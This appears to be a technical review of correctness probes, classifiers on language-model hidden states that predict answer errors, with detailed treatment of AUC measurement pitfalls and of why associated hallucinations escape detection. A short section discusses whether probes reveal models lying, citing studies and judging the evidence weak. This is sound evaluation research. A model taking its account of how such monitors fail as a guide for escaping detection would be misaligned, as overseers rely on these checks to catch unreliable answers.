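# What determines how well correctness probes detect errors in language models

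## What is a correctness probe?

A correctness probe is a small classifier that estimates how likely a large language model's answer is to be correct. Its input is a set of numbers that the model computes while it processes a question or writes an answer. Training the probe leaves the model unchanged. Language models write wrong answers in much the same confident prose as right ones, so some researchers build probes for uses such as flagging doubtful answers or passing hard questions to a stronger model. Others use probes to study what information a model contains about its own reliability.

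Researchers report success with correctness probes ranging from barely better than chance to almost perfect. Understanding that range first requires knowing what goes into a probe and exactly what it predicts.

### From a trivia question to a score

TriviaQA is a large collection of trivia questions with reference answers, such as "What is the collective name of the four holy books of the Hindu religion?" In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) put tens of thousands of these questions to six openly available models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter model.

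The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers, 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer updates every token's list using information from earlier tokens. The list for one token after one layer is called a hidden state, and in this model it has 4,096 numbers. The model uses the last token's hidden state after the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

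Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues stored the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They then had the model answer by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. They compared each answer with the reference and labeled it 1 if correct or 0 if wrong. The question about the Hindu books becomes one row in a table, with 4,096 numbers and a label that is 1 if the model answered "the Vedas".

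They did this for about 60,000 TriviaQA questions. They used 10,000 of them only to choose a layer (layer 14 for this model) and split the rest into five parts. They trained the probe on four parts and tested it on the fifth, rotating which part was held out. Testing on held-out questions matters because a classifier with thousands of inputs per question can easily learn chance patterns in its training set. On these questions, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUC of 0.804, which means that a randomly chosen question the model got right scored higher than a randomly chosen one it got wrong about 80% of the time.

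### The simplest probe, and two alternatives

The classifier in this experiment needs no optimisation at all. Average the hidden states of the questions the model answered correctly and call the result $\mu_{\text{true}}$. Do the same for the wrong ones to get $\mu_{\text{false}}$. The probe is the difference between the two averages:

$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

To score a new hidden state $h$, subtract the midpoint of the two averages, $\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_{\text{true}} + \mu_{\text{false}})$, and measure how far the remainder points along $w$:

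$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Suppose hidden states had only two entries, with correct cases averaging $(4, 3)$ and wrong ones $(1, -1)$. Then $w = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and the midpoint is $(2.5, 1)$. A new state at $(3.5, 2)$ differs from the midpoint by $(1, 1)$ and scores $(3 + 4)/5 = 1.4$, on the correct side. A state at $(7.5, -1)$ also scores 1.4, because the probe ignores any movement at right angles to $w$. The score is not a probability. Subtracting the midpoint sets the score's zero point and dividing by the length of $w$ sets its scale. Neither step changes the ranking of the states, so neither affects the AUC.

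Such a probe needs little data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from as few as 160 examples, and 2,560 were enough to match the results from the full training set. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that a direction computed from just fifty labelled examples separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.693.

The difference of means has an obvious weakness. It weights each entry of the hidden state by the gap between the two averages and takes no account of how much that entry varies for unrelated reasons. Logistic regression, the most common alternative, also computes a weighted sum of the entries, but it adjusts the weights until the predicted probability

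$$p(\text{correct} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^{\top} h + b)}}$$

fits the training labels as well as possible, where $b$ is a constant that it learns too. A small neural network can go further and use combinations of entries that no weighted sum captures. The extra freedom does not always pay. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained both kinds of probe on maths and programming tasks. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, set to reason at length about maths, the neural network had an AUC of 0.76 and logistic regression 0.64. For a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the neural network fell to 0.56 while logistic regression reached 0.91.

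Many researchers prefer the simpler probes for another reason. If a single direction can separate correct answers from incorrect ones, the information was presumably already accessible in the hidden state, whereas a powerful classifier might have computed much of it.

### Three tasks that go by similar names

The literature uses "correctness", "truthfulness" and "hallucination detection" loosely, and the words cover three different prediction tasks.

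An in-advance probe predicts success before the model answers, as in the trivia example. It gives correct and incorrect answers to the same question the same score, because it reads the hidden state from before the answers diverge. A single score per question is enough for deciding which model should handle a request. Lugoloobi and colleagues used in-advance probes for this purpose and matched their best single model on a set of competition maths problems at up to 70% lower cost. In-advance probes also work on code. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.881 for predicting whether a model's first attempt at a program will pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657, so some of the probe's apparent success at reading the model's self-knowledge may only reflect that long prompts describe hard tasks.

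An answer probe uses hidden states from the answer or from the tokens after it, so it can give different scores to different answers to the same question. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained logistic regressions of this kind on four models and ten datasets, mostly with 10,000 questions for training and another 10,000 for testing. If the model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", their best probes use the hidden state at "Hartford". For Mistral-7b-Instruct on TriviaQA, a probe at the last token of the exact answer had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.76 for a probe at the end of the question.

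The third task is to judge whether a supplied statement is true. A person or a program writes the statement, the model reads it, and the label records whether it is true. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34" is false whichever model reads it, and few models would produce it. Catching such sentences does not show that a classifier can catch a model's own mistakes, which tend to be more plausible. Another problem, noted in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), is that a two-way classifier has to call every statement true or false, even one that has no definite truth value.

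In this report, "correctness probe" means only an in-advance probe or an answer probe, but some experiments mix the tasks. *LUMOS* (2026) applies a method for judging statements to multiple-choice questions. It joins the question to each of its four options, scores all four, and counts how often the top-scoring option is correct. This tests whether the hidden states can be used to pick out a correct answer, but gives little evidence about whether a probe would detect the model's own wrong answers.

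### The rival detectors

A probe needs labelled examples. It also needs access to the model's hidden states, which companies that sell models through an API generally do not provide. Given these requirements, a probe is worth using only if it has an advantage over methods that use just the model's output.

The correctness signal that takes the least compute is token probability. A model assigns a probability to each token as it writes an answer. One can multiply these probabilities, average their logarithms or take the lowest, and treat a low result as a sign that the answer may be wrong.

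Another method, called P(True), is to ask the model whether its answer is correct. The experimenter shows the model the question and its proposed answer, offers the options "True" and "False", and uses the probability the model assigns to "True" as the score.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced, measures how much the meaning of the answer changes when the model answers the same question several times with some randomness. Answers that imply each other go into one cluster $c$, the probabilities within a cluster add up to $p(c \mid x)$ for the question $x$, and the entropy is

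$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

In the paper's example, a model is asked for the capital of France. If it answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", ordinary entropy over answer strings is still 0.94, but semantic entropy drops to 0.33, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing and have a combined probability of 0.9.

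Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compared semantic entropy with other methods over 30 combinations of model and task, sampling ten answers per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe, a logistic regression on the model's final hidden state. The researchers acknowledge that semantic entropy misses errors a model makes consistently. If a model has learned a misconception and repeats it in all ten samples, the entropy is zero, just as it is when a model is consistently right.

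### The datasets

A handful of question sets recur throughout this research.

- TriviaQA has trivia questions on a wide range of subjects, usually put to the model without any supporting text.
- HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts. It comes with Wikipedia passages, which experimenters can show to the model or withhold.
- PopQA has about 14,000 questions on single facts about people, places and works, along with a measure of how often people view each subject's Wikipedia page, so one can compare famous subjects with obscure ones.
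- GSM8K has about 8,000 school-level arithmetic problems told as short stories.
- SciQ has multiple-choice science exam questions written by crowdworkers.
- HaluEval pairs questions, dialogues and documents with correct responses and with plausible false ones written by ChatGPT.

The SciQ and HaluEval datasets come with wrong answers. A probe trained on either dataset therefore classifies supplied text, unless the experimenter discards those answers and has the model under test write its own.

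### The early claims

Two papers did most to start the field. The first, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022), examined whether a model can evaluate its own answers and predict which questions it will get right. The researchers introduced P(True) for the evaluation. For the prediction, they added an extra output to models of up to 52 billion parameters and trained it to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They created the labels by sampling 30 answers per question. If 20 were correct, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled as known and 10 labelled as unknown.

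On held-out TriviaQA questions, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUC of 0.864. The same predictor, trained only on trivia, scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.624 on GSM8K. Kadavath and colleagues claimed that models predict their own success well on familiar kinds of question and that this ability partly carries over to new ones. Later papers often cite the result as evidence for probes, but Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the entire model along with the new output, so the hidden states could change to suit the task. A probe on a frozen model has to use the hidden states as they are. They also noted in a footnote that the predictor might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether this particular model can answer it, a doubt that has persisted in the field.

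Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argued in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* that a model must represent whether a sentence is true, because the plausible next words depend on it, and that a classifier should be able to extract this information. They fed 6,084 true and false statements on six topics to two models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, and trained a classifier, a neural network with three small hidden layers, on the resulting hidden states. They tested the classifier on topics it had not seen in training. At each model's best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b, compared with 50% for guessing.

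These statements were supplied to the model, but the paper's title is about a model's own lies. The closest experiment to this used 245 statements that OPT-6.7b had written itself. Accuracy was between 56% and 64% depending on the layer, with AUCs from 0.66 to 0.76. Accuracy was low partly because the cut-off was badly placed, and the classifier labelled about 70% of the statements as true. Resetting the cut-off on some of the new statements raised the best layer's accuracy to 71% on the rest. These results are decent evidence that hidden states carry some information about truth, but weak evidence that they reveal lying.

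*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) directly examines whether language models lie. It compares the top answer from each of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with the top answer from a probe on the model's hidden states. The probes were more accurate (for example, 88.6% against 84.1% for GPT-J on SciQ). But on two of the three datasets, the probe was rarely confidently right when the model was confidently wrong. Usually, when they disagreed, one of them was unsure, and much of the probes' advantage came from more accurate estimates of uncertainty.

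More recent work casts doubt on whether a probe trained on correctness labels detects correctness at all. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, notes that a model usually endorses its right answers and rejects its wrong ones when asked, so a probe could track the model's judgement of its answer and still look accurate. To separate the two, Lu collected cases where they conflict, such as when a model gives 197 for 14 × 14 and then affirms it, or gives the right answer and then rejects it. The cases covered mathematics and questions about film casts, for four models of up to 14 billion parameters. A difference-of-means probe was fitted on correctness labels in one subject and tested on conflicts in the other. In all eight comparisons, it tended to rank endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones, following the model's judgement rather than correctness.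 Lu kept only cases where the model's verdict was confident, so the experiment does not measure how common these conflicts are in ordinary use.

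## What does the AUC measure?

The AUC measures how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. To compute it, pair every correct answer in the test set with every wrong one. A pair earns one point if the correct answer has the higher score, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise. The AUC is the total divided by the number of pairs:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_c\, n_w} \sum_{i=1}^{n_c} \sum_{j=1}^{n_w} \left( \mathbb{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_i = s_j] \right)$$

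Here $i$ runs over the $n_c$ correct answers, $j$ runs over the $n_w$ wrong ones, and $s$ is the score.

Suppose a probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and two wrong answers the scores 0.6 and 0.5. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The correct answers at 0.9 and 0.8 both score higher than both wrong answers, which adds four points. The correct answer at 0.5 scores lower than one wrong answer and ties with the other, which adds half a point. The AUC is 4.5/6 = 0.75. A score unrelated to correctness would have an AUC of about 0.5.

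AUC stands for "area under the curve". To turn a score into an error detector, one picks a threshold and flags every answer that scores below it. Raising the threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct answers. The curve, called the ROC curve, plots the share of wrong answers flagged against the share of correct answers flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the AUC from the pair count, which statisticians have known since at least 1982 (*Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization*, 2026).

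### What the AUC leaves out

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration, such as whether answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) tests confidence scores for models that accept sound, images and video. One is self-consistency, the share of sampled answers that agree with the most common answer. For MiniCPM-o 4.5, the average gap between this score and the actual accuracy was 0.20. Rescaling the score using some labelled questions cut the gap to 0.06 but didn't change the AUC, because it kept the answers in the same order. A detector that gives every answer the same score, equal to the model's overall accuracy, is well calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5.

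The AUC also averages over all thresholds, although a detector in use has only one. For example, detector A might give 60% of the errors lower scores than any correct answer, and score the other 40% no differently from correct answers. Detector B might give 60% of the correct answers higher scores than any error, and score the other 40% no differently from errors. Both have an AUC of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, but A can catch 60% of the errors with no false alarms, while B has to flag 24% of the correct answers to catch as many.

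How much those false alarms matter depends on how common errors are, which the AUC does not show either. Take a detector that catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of correct answers, and apply it to 1,000 answers:

| | Half the answers are wrong | 5% of the answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 500 | 50 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 400 | 40 |
| Correct answers flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Precision (share of flagged answers that are wrong) | 89% | 30% |

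The detector operates at the same point on the same ROC curve in both columns, so its AUC is identical. But when only 5% of the answers are wrong, about seven in ten of its warnings are false. Researchers often build test sets in which a large share of the answers are wrong, and a detector that looks precise on them may give mostly false warnings on a model that is usually right.

Some papers therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the share of errors caught. Unlike the AUC, this area depends on the error rate, so the two need to be read together. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) applies SelfCheckGPT, a method that looks for contradictions between an answer and further samples, to the medical model MedGemma-4B. The precision-recall area was 0.77, while the AUC was 0.50, no better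 than chance. Because 76.5% of the model's answers were wrong, flagging answers at random would also have had a precision of about 0.77.

### Averaging over kinds of error

Because the AUC is an average over pairs, one can split it into parts. Suppose the wrong answers fall into several kinds, and a share $\pi_k$ of them belongs to kind $k$. A randomly chosen wrong answer is of kind $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, and it then faces a randomly chosen correct answer. So

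$$\text{AUC} = \sum_k \pi_k\, \text{AUC}_k$$

where $\text{AUC}_k$ compares only the errors of kind $k$ with all the correct answers.

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) derives this formula for a detector that samples three answers to a question and measures how much they disagree. The paper divides errors into those where the model mostly repeats one wrong answer and those where its wrong answers vary. One of the models tested is LLaDA 8B, which fills in masked tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right. On TriviaQA, 77.4% of its errors were repeated ones. The detector's AUC was 0.506 for these and 0.963 for the varied errors. The weighted average is 0.774 × 0.506 + 0.226 × 0.963 = 0.609, which matches the reported overall AUC.

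Some of the gap between the two kinds of error arises by construction, because agreement among the samples both defines the kinds and produces the score. The formula still holds. On a second model, Dream 7B, the same detector had an AUC of 0.511 for repeated errors and 0.881 for varied ones, so it was about as poor as on LLaDA for repeated errors and worse for varied ones. But only 30.3% of Dream's errors were repeated, so the formula gives an overall AUC of 0.77. This is much higher than on LLaDA, entirely because of the mix of errors. The AUC of a correctness probe can also shift between models or datasets because the mix of errors differs.

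### Pairs from the same question

When a test set has several answers per question, some pairs contain two answers to the same question and others contain answers to different questions. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the pooled AUC as an average over these two groups:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\, \text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\, \text{AUC}_{\text{between}}$$

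Here $\lambda$ is the share of correct–wrong pairs that come from the same question.

An example from Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, shows why the distinction matters. A model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. A score assigns 1 to every answer to the easy question and 0 to every answer to the hard one, so it depends only on the question. There are ten correct and ten wrong answers, which makes 100 pairs:

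| Correct answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard question | Hard question | 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy question | Hard question | 81 | 81 |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 90 |

The pooled AUC is 0.90. Eighteen pairs come from the same question, so $\lambda$ is 0.18. All eighteen are ties, so the within-question AUC is exactly 0.5. The between-question AUC is 81/82, or about 0.99. The score would help decide which questions to send to a stronger model, but it would not help choose between two answers to the same question.

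The 0.90 also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. If the model got the easy question right six times in ten and the hard one four times in ten, the same score would have a pooled AUC of only 0.60. A probe that detects difficulty will therefore have a higher AUC on a dataset that mixes trivial and near-impossible questions than on one where every question is moderately difficult.

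In practice $\lambda$ is usually far smaller than 0.18. With one answer per question, as in the TriviaQA experiment of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, there are no same-question pairs and $\lambda$ is zero. Sampling more answers per question barely raises it, because $\lambda$ cannot exceed one divided by the number of questions when every question has the same number of answers. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* scores all four options for 500 multiple-choice questions, which gives 500 correct options, 1,499 wrong ones and about 750,000 pairs of a correct and a wrong option. Only one in 500 of these pairs comes from the same question. The AUC of 0.693 is therefore almost no evidence of whether the method can pick the right option from the four, which is what a multiple-choice test requires.

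This is not a serious problem for an in-advance probe, which is only meant to rank questions. It gives each question one score, so its within-question AUC is always 0.5. For an answer probe, a high pooled AUC is ambiguous. A perfect detector of wrong answers would have a between-question AUC of 1, but a good measure of question difficulty can come close, as in the example. Measuring the within-question AUC distinguishes the two. Bulut did this for one probe with a pooled AUC of 0.849 and found a within-question AUC of 0.496.

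Researchers compute the within-question AUC in different ways. The formula above weights every pair equally, so a question with five correct and five wrong answers contributes 25 pairs and one with a nine-to-one split contributes nine. Zhou and colleagues instead compute an AUC for each question and weight all questions equally. Both methods exclude questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, because these have no pairs of correct and wrong answers to compare.

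### Pooling datasets

The arithmetic is the same with two datasets in place of the two questions. If the model gets 90% right on one dataset and 10% right on another of equal size, a score that only identifies the dataset has an AUC of 0.90.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) shows how large the effect can be on real results. Krsteski and Meyer gathered the successes and failures of 497 AI agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. They scored each attempt by the agent's estimated ability minus the task's difficulty, and computed the AUC, which is how often a successful attempt outscored a failed one. With difficulties fitted to the results, the AUC was 0.937. When they instead gave every task the mean difficulty of its benchmark, which removed all differences in difficulty within a benchmark, the AUC was still 0.806.

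Only part of that comes from differences between benchmarks. Treating every task as equally hard gave an AUC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. A correctness probe for a single model would not benefit from differences between agents. But the example shows that a predictor can reach an AUC above 0.8 without being able to rank tasks within a benchmark.

Pooling can change which method looks best. Ghinassi and colleagues compared methods on a benchmark with four parts that differ sharply in difficulty. With MiniCPM-o 4.5, the model's stated probability that its answer was correct had a pooled AUC of 0.698, compared with 0.650 for a score based on its written reasoning. When they averaged the AUCs of the four parts, the stated probability fell slightly behind, with 0.656 against 0.660. The model tended to state higher confidence on the parts where it did better,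 which raised the pooled AUC for its stated probabilities.

The bias can also go the other way. In simulations for breast cancer screening, *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) combines two sets of images on which a classifier has the same AUC. The combined AUC is higher than the AUC on each set if the classifier's scores are generally higher on the set with more cancers, and lower if its scores are generally lower on that set.

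Even within a single dataset, the AUC can depend on how researchers combine results from cross-validation. They train a separate classifier for each part of the data, and two classifiers may put their scores on slightly different scales. Researchers can either average the AUCs of the parts or pool all the scores and compute one AUC. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), the method with the best average on a dataset of long answers, 0.731, fell to 0.688 after pooling, behind another method at 0.728. Researchers who report an AUC over several parts need to state which of the two they computed.

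### How uncertain is an AUC?

A test set can contain many pairs but little information, because the pairs reuse the same answers. With ten errors, each error accounts for a tenth of the AUC, however many correct answers there are.

Mittal and Mittal (2026) had a similar problem in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, but with too few correct answers rather than too few errors. They asked two small models 200 trivia questions each and tested four detectors that use only the output. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 12 questions correctly and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered five. Qwen's answers form 975 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, but each correct answer appears in a fifth of the pairs, so a single correct answer can change the AUC by up to 0.2.

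Researchers usually measure this uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw a new test set of the same size at random from the old one, allowing repeats, recompute the AUC, and do this at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. For semantic entropy on the Llama model, the AUC was 0.691 and the interval ran from 0.499 to 0.859, so the detector could be anything from useless to good.

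Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking of the detectors reverses between the two models, and that a simple word-overlap measure is statistically tied with more elaborate methods. There is too little data to support either conclusion. On Qwen, all four AUCs lay between 0.856 and 0.892, so their order could easily be due to chance. Overlapping confidence intervals don't establish a tie either, because when two detectors score the same answers, much of the uncertainty is common to both and cancels in the difference. Using answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Ghinassi and colleagues found overlapping intervals for self-consistency (0.576 to 0.618) and their own combined score (0.592 to 0.634). But a bootstrap of the difference showed that the combined score was ahead by 0.016, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.025 that excludes zero.

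If a test set has several answers per question, the bootstrap should draw whole questions rather than individual answers, since answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. Bulut's pooled AUC of 0.849 came from 1,024 answers to only 128 problems, and the interval ran from 0.735 to 0.919. Repeating the training with different random seeds does not measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), the standard error of the AUC was at most 0.006 across training runs, but between 0.007 and 0.016 when the bootstrap drew questions. Papers sometimes present a difference of 0.01 between detectors as progress, but it can be smaller than the standard error from drawing questions.

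### Reversed signals

An AUC below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank wrong answers above correct ones. Howard (2026) points out in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* that a score with an AUC of 0 separates the two groups perfectly and only needs to be reversed. It is therefore tempting to report the larger of the AUC and 1 − AUC.

Reporting the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC is misleading for a detector whose direction is supposed to be known in advance. A correctness probe learns from its training labels which direction means "correct". If its AUC on a new dataset is 0.30, it would tend to flag correct answers more readily than wrong ones, and reporting 0.70 makes this failure look like a success. The larger value is also biased upwards because it can never fall below 0.5. With ten correct and ten wrong answers, it would average about 0.6 even if the probe's scores were random.

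*HalluScan* (2026) includes such a correction. On models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, three of its six detectors, including semantic entropy, gave slightly higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to hallucinated ones, and the published results use the reversed scores for those three. The paper's explanation is that small models converge on common misconceptions when they are wrong and vary their wording when they are right. *HalluScan* reports the reversal as a finding, but the corrected AUC alone does not show that semantic entropy, used as intended, gave correct answers the higher hallucination scores.

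Reversing scores for part of a test set can create an apparent signal when the results are pooled. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a pooled AUC of 0.556 for a consistency score. It argues that this understates the signal, because the score's relation to hallucination runs in opposite directions in different model families and pooling cancels it out. Yet the AUC was only 0.524 among the Llama models and 0.509 among the GPT and Mistral models. With so little signal inside either group, reversing the score for one of them could raise the pooled AUC substantially only through pairs that compare an answer from one group with an answer from the other.

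Researchers can legitimately reverse a score if they choose its direction on separate labelled data before looking at the test set. Ghinassi and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to 200 validation questions about audio and found that, for Gemini's answers, higher self-consistency went with lower accuracy. Self-consistency had an AUC of 0.45 on the test questions, so the relationship was reversed there too.

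## Which wrong answers look like right answers inside the model?

The AUC averages over kinds of error, so a probe with a high AUC can still miss one kind almost completely. The leading explanation for which kind it misses is that probes detect recall rather than truth. A model computes its answer differently when it has learned something about the subject of a question than when it has to guess. Recalled answers are usually right and guesses are usually wrong, so a probe trained on correctness labels can do well just by separating the two. It will then miss wrong answers that come from recall.

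### Recalled errors and guesses

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, test this explanation directly. They illustrate it with three prompts. Given "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", a model that has learned nothing about this person may continue with "Portland". Given "Barack Obama studied in the city of", it may answer "Chicago", because the two names often occur together in its training text. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the same association may produce "Chicago" again, although the right answer is Honolulu. (The paper counts the second answer as correct. Obama actually taught in Chicago and studied elsewhere, but the argument works just as well with "taught".)

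An unassociated hallucination, such as "Portland", is a wrong answer with no strong learned link to the subject. An associated hallucination, such as "Chicago" as a birthplace, comes from a strong but misleading link.

Cheang and colleagues took facts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth from Wikidata, a public database. They turned these into 12,293 prompts, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is", and had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete them by greedy decoding.

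To sort the wrong answers, they relied on an existing account of how models retrieve facts. In the early layers, the model builds up information about the subject in the hidden states of the subject's tokens. In the middle layers, attention, the mechanism that lets one token draw on earlier ones, carries this information to the last token. The upper layers then extract the answer. Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original distribution $P$ and the distribution $Q$ after blocking:

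$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_t P(t) \log_2 \frac{P(t)}{M(t)} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_t Q(t) \log_2 \frac{Q(t)}{M(t)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if the two distributions have no token in common. A large value means the answer depended heavily on the subject. Wrong answers counted as associated if their divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

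| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Cheang and colleagues then trained and tested detectors on each kind of error separately, with 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors for training and 200 of each for testing. These are the average AUCs over five random splits:

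| What the detector uses | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer token | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

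For Llama, the AUCs range from 0.48 to 0.69 on associated hallucinations and from 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated ones. The best probe retains some signal on associated errors, so the hidden states of right and wrong recall are not identical. Only 16% of Llama's errors were associated, so a single probe that matched both last-token figures would have an overall AUC of 0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 = 0.89, despite being much worse at detecting associated errors.

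Part of this result follows from how the errors are labeled. An error counts as unassociated only if it depends less on the subject than the average correct answer does, so anything in the hidden state that tracks this dependence will help a probe tell unassociated errors from correct answers. Some correct answers also fall below that average, so a wrong answer can depend on its subject as much as they do and still be labeled unassociated.

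Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that, given their labels, a strong effect of attention is unsurprising, and they offer other checks. Corrupting the hidden states of the subject's tokens, or of the last token, disrupted correct answers and associated hallucinations similarly but affected unassociated hallucinations less. The subject's hidden states were about as large for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, but up to 5% smaller for unassociated ones. At layer 25, the last-token states of unassociated hallucinations also resembled each other more closely, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, against 0.2 for each of the other two groups. This is presumably because little besides the wording of the prompt had shaped them.

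These checks still rely on the model's internal states, and corrupting the subject's states also changes what attention can carry forward. Two other checks use only external information. The first uses the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, a rough proxy for how often the subject appears in the training text. For the least-viewed subjects, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated hallucinations. For the most-viewed, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated hallucinations therefore rise from about 1% of errors on the least-viewed subjects to 29% on the most-viewed, where unassociated ones are still more common. For the second check, Cheang and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt and scored their consistency. This score had an AUC of 0.84 on Llama's unassociated errors and 0.62 on its associated ones.

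A fine-tuning experiment gave a similar result. Llama was fine-tuned to refuse questions on which it had produced unassociated hallucinations, while keeping its correct answers. On new questions, it refused 82% of the unassociated cases but only 28% of the associated ones. This was nearly the same rate at which it refused questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%).

### Planting an association

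Cheang and colleagues had to infer which errors came from associations. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created the associations themselves. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as birth city and employer, and trained small language models on their biographies. A person's surname determined the attribute with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the researchers chose it at random. At $\rho = 0$ the surname carries no information about the attribute, and at $\rho = 0.9$ it nearly determines it.

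They then asked for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and of invented people who were not in it, some made by changing a known person's middle name. As $\rho$ rose, every kind of detector they tested, including linear probes on hidden states, became worse at telling the two groups apart. The same happened when they taught the biographies to SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model.

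This is good causal evidence that a strong association makes hallucinations harder to detect, and the evidence does not depend on blocking attention. But the test separates people the model has seen from people it has not, which is slightly different from detecting errors, and raising $\rho$ affects both groups. When surnames are informative, the model can also answer questions about people it has seen by using the surname instead of recalling the individual. Some of the drop in AUC may therefore come from correct answers becoming more like guesses.

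Wang and colleagues also looked for the effect in ordinary models, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model answered "Association for Computing Machinery", but the correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The researchers measured the strength of such associations by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the question's entities and the answer's by the number that mention either. For "computer scientist", this overlap was 0.0785 with the model's answer and 0.0099 with the correct one.

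They sorted the answers of GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B into five groups by this overlap. The AUCs of all the detectors, including linear probes, fell steadily as the overlap rose, and most detectors were barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap. This result is weaker evidence than the synthetic one because questions with high overlap may differ from the others in other ways, but it extends the pattern to larger models and to more varied questions than four facts about people.

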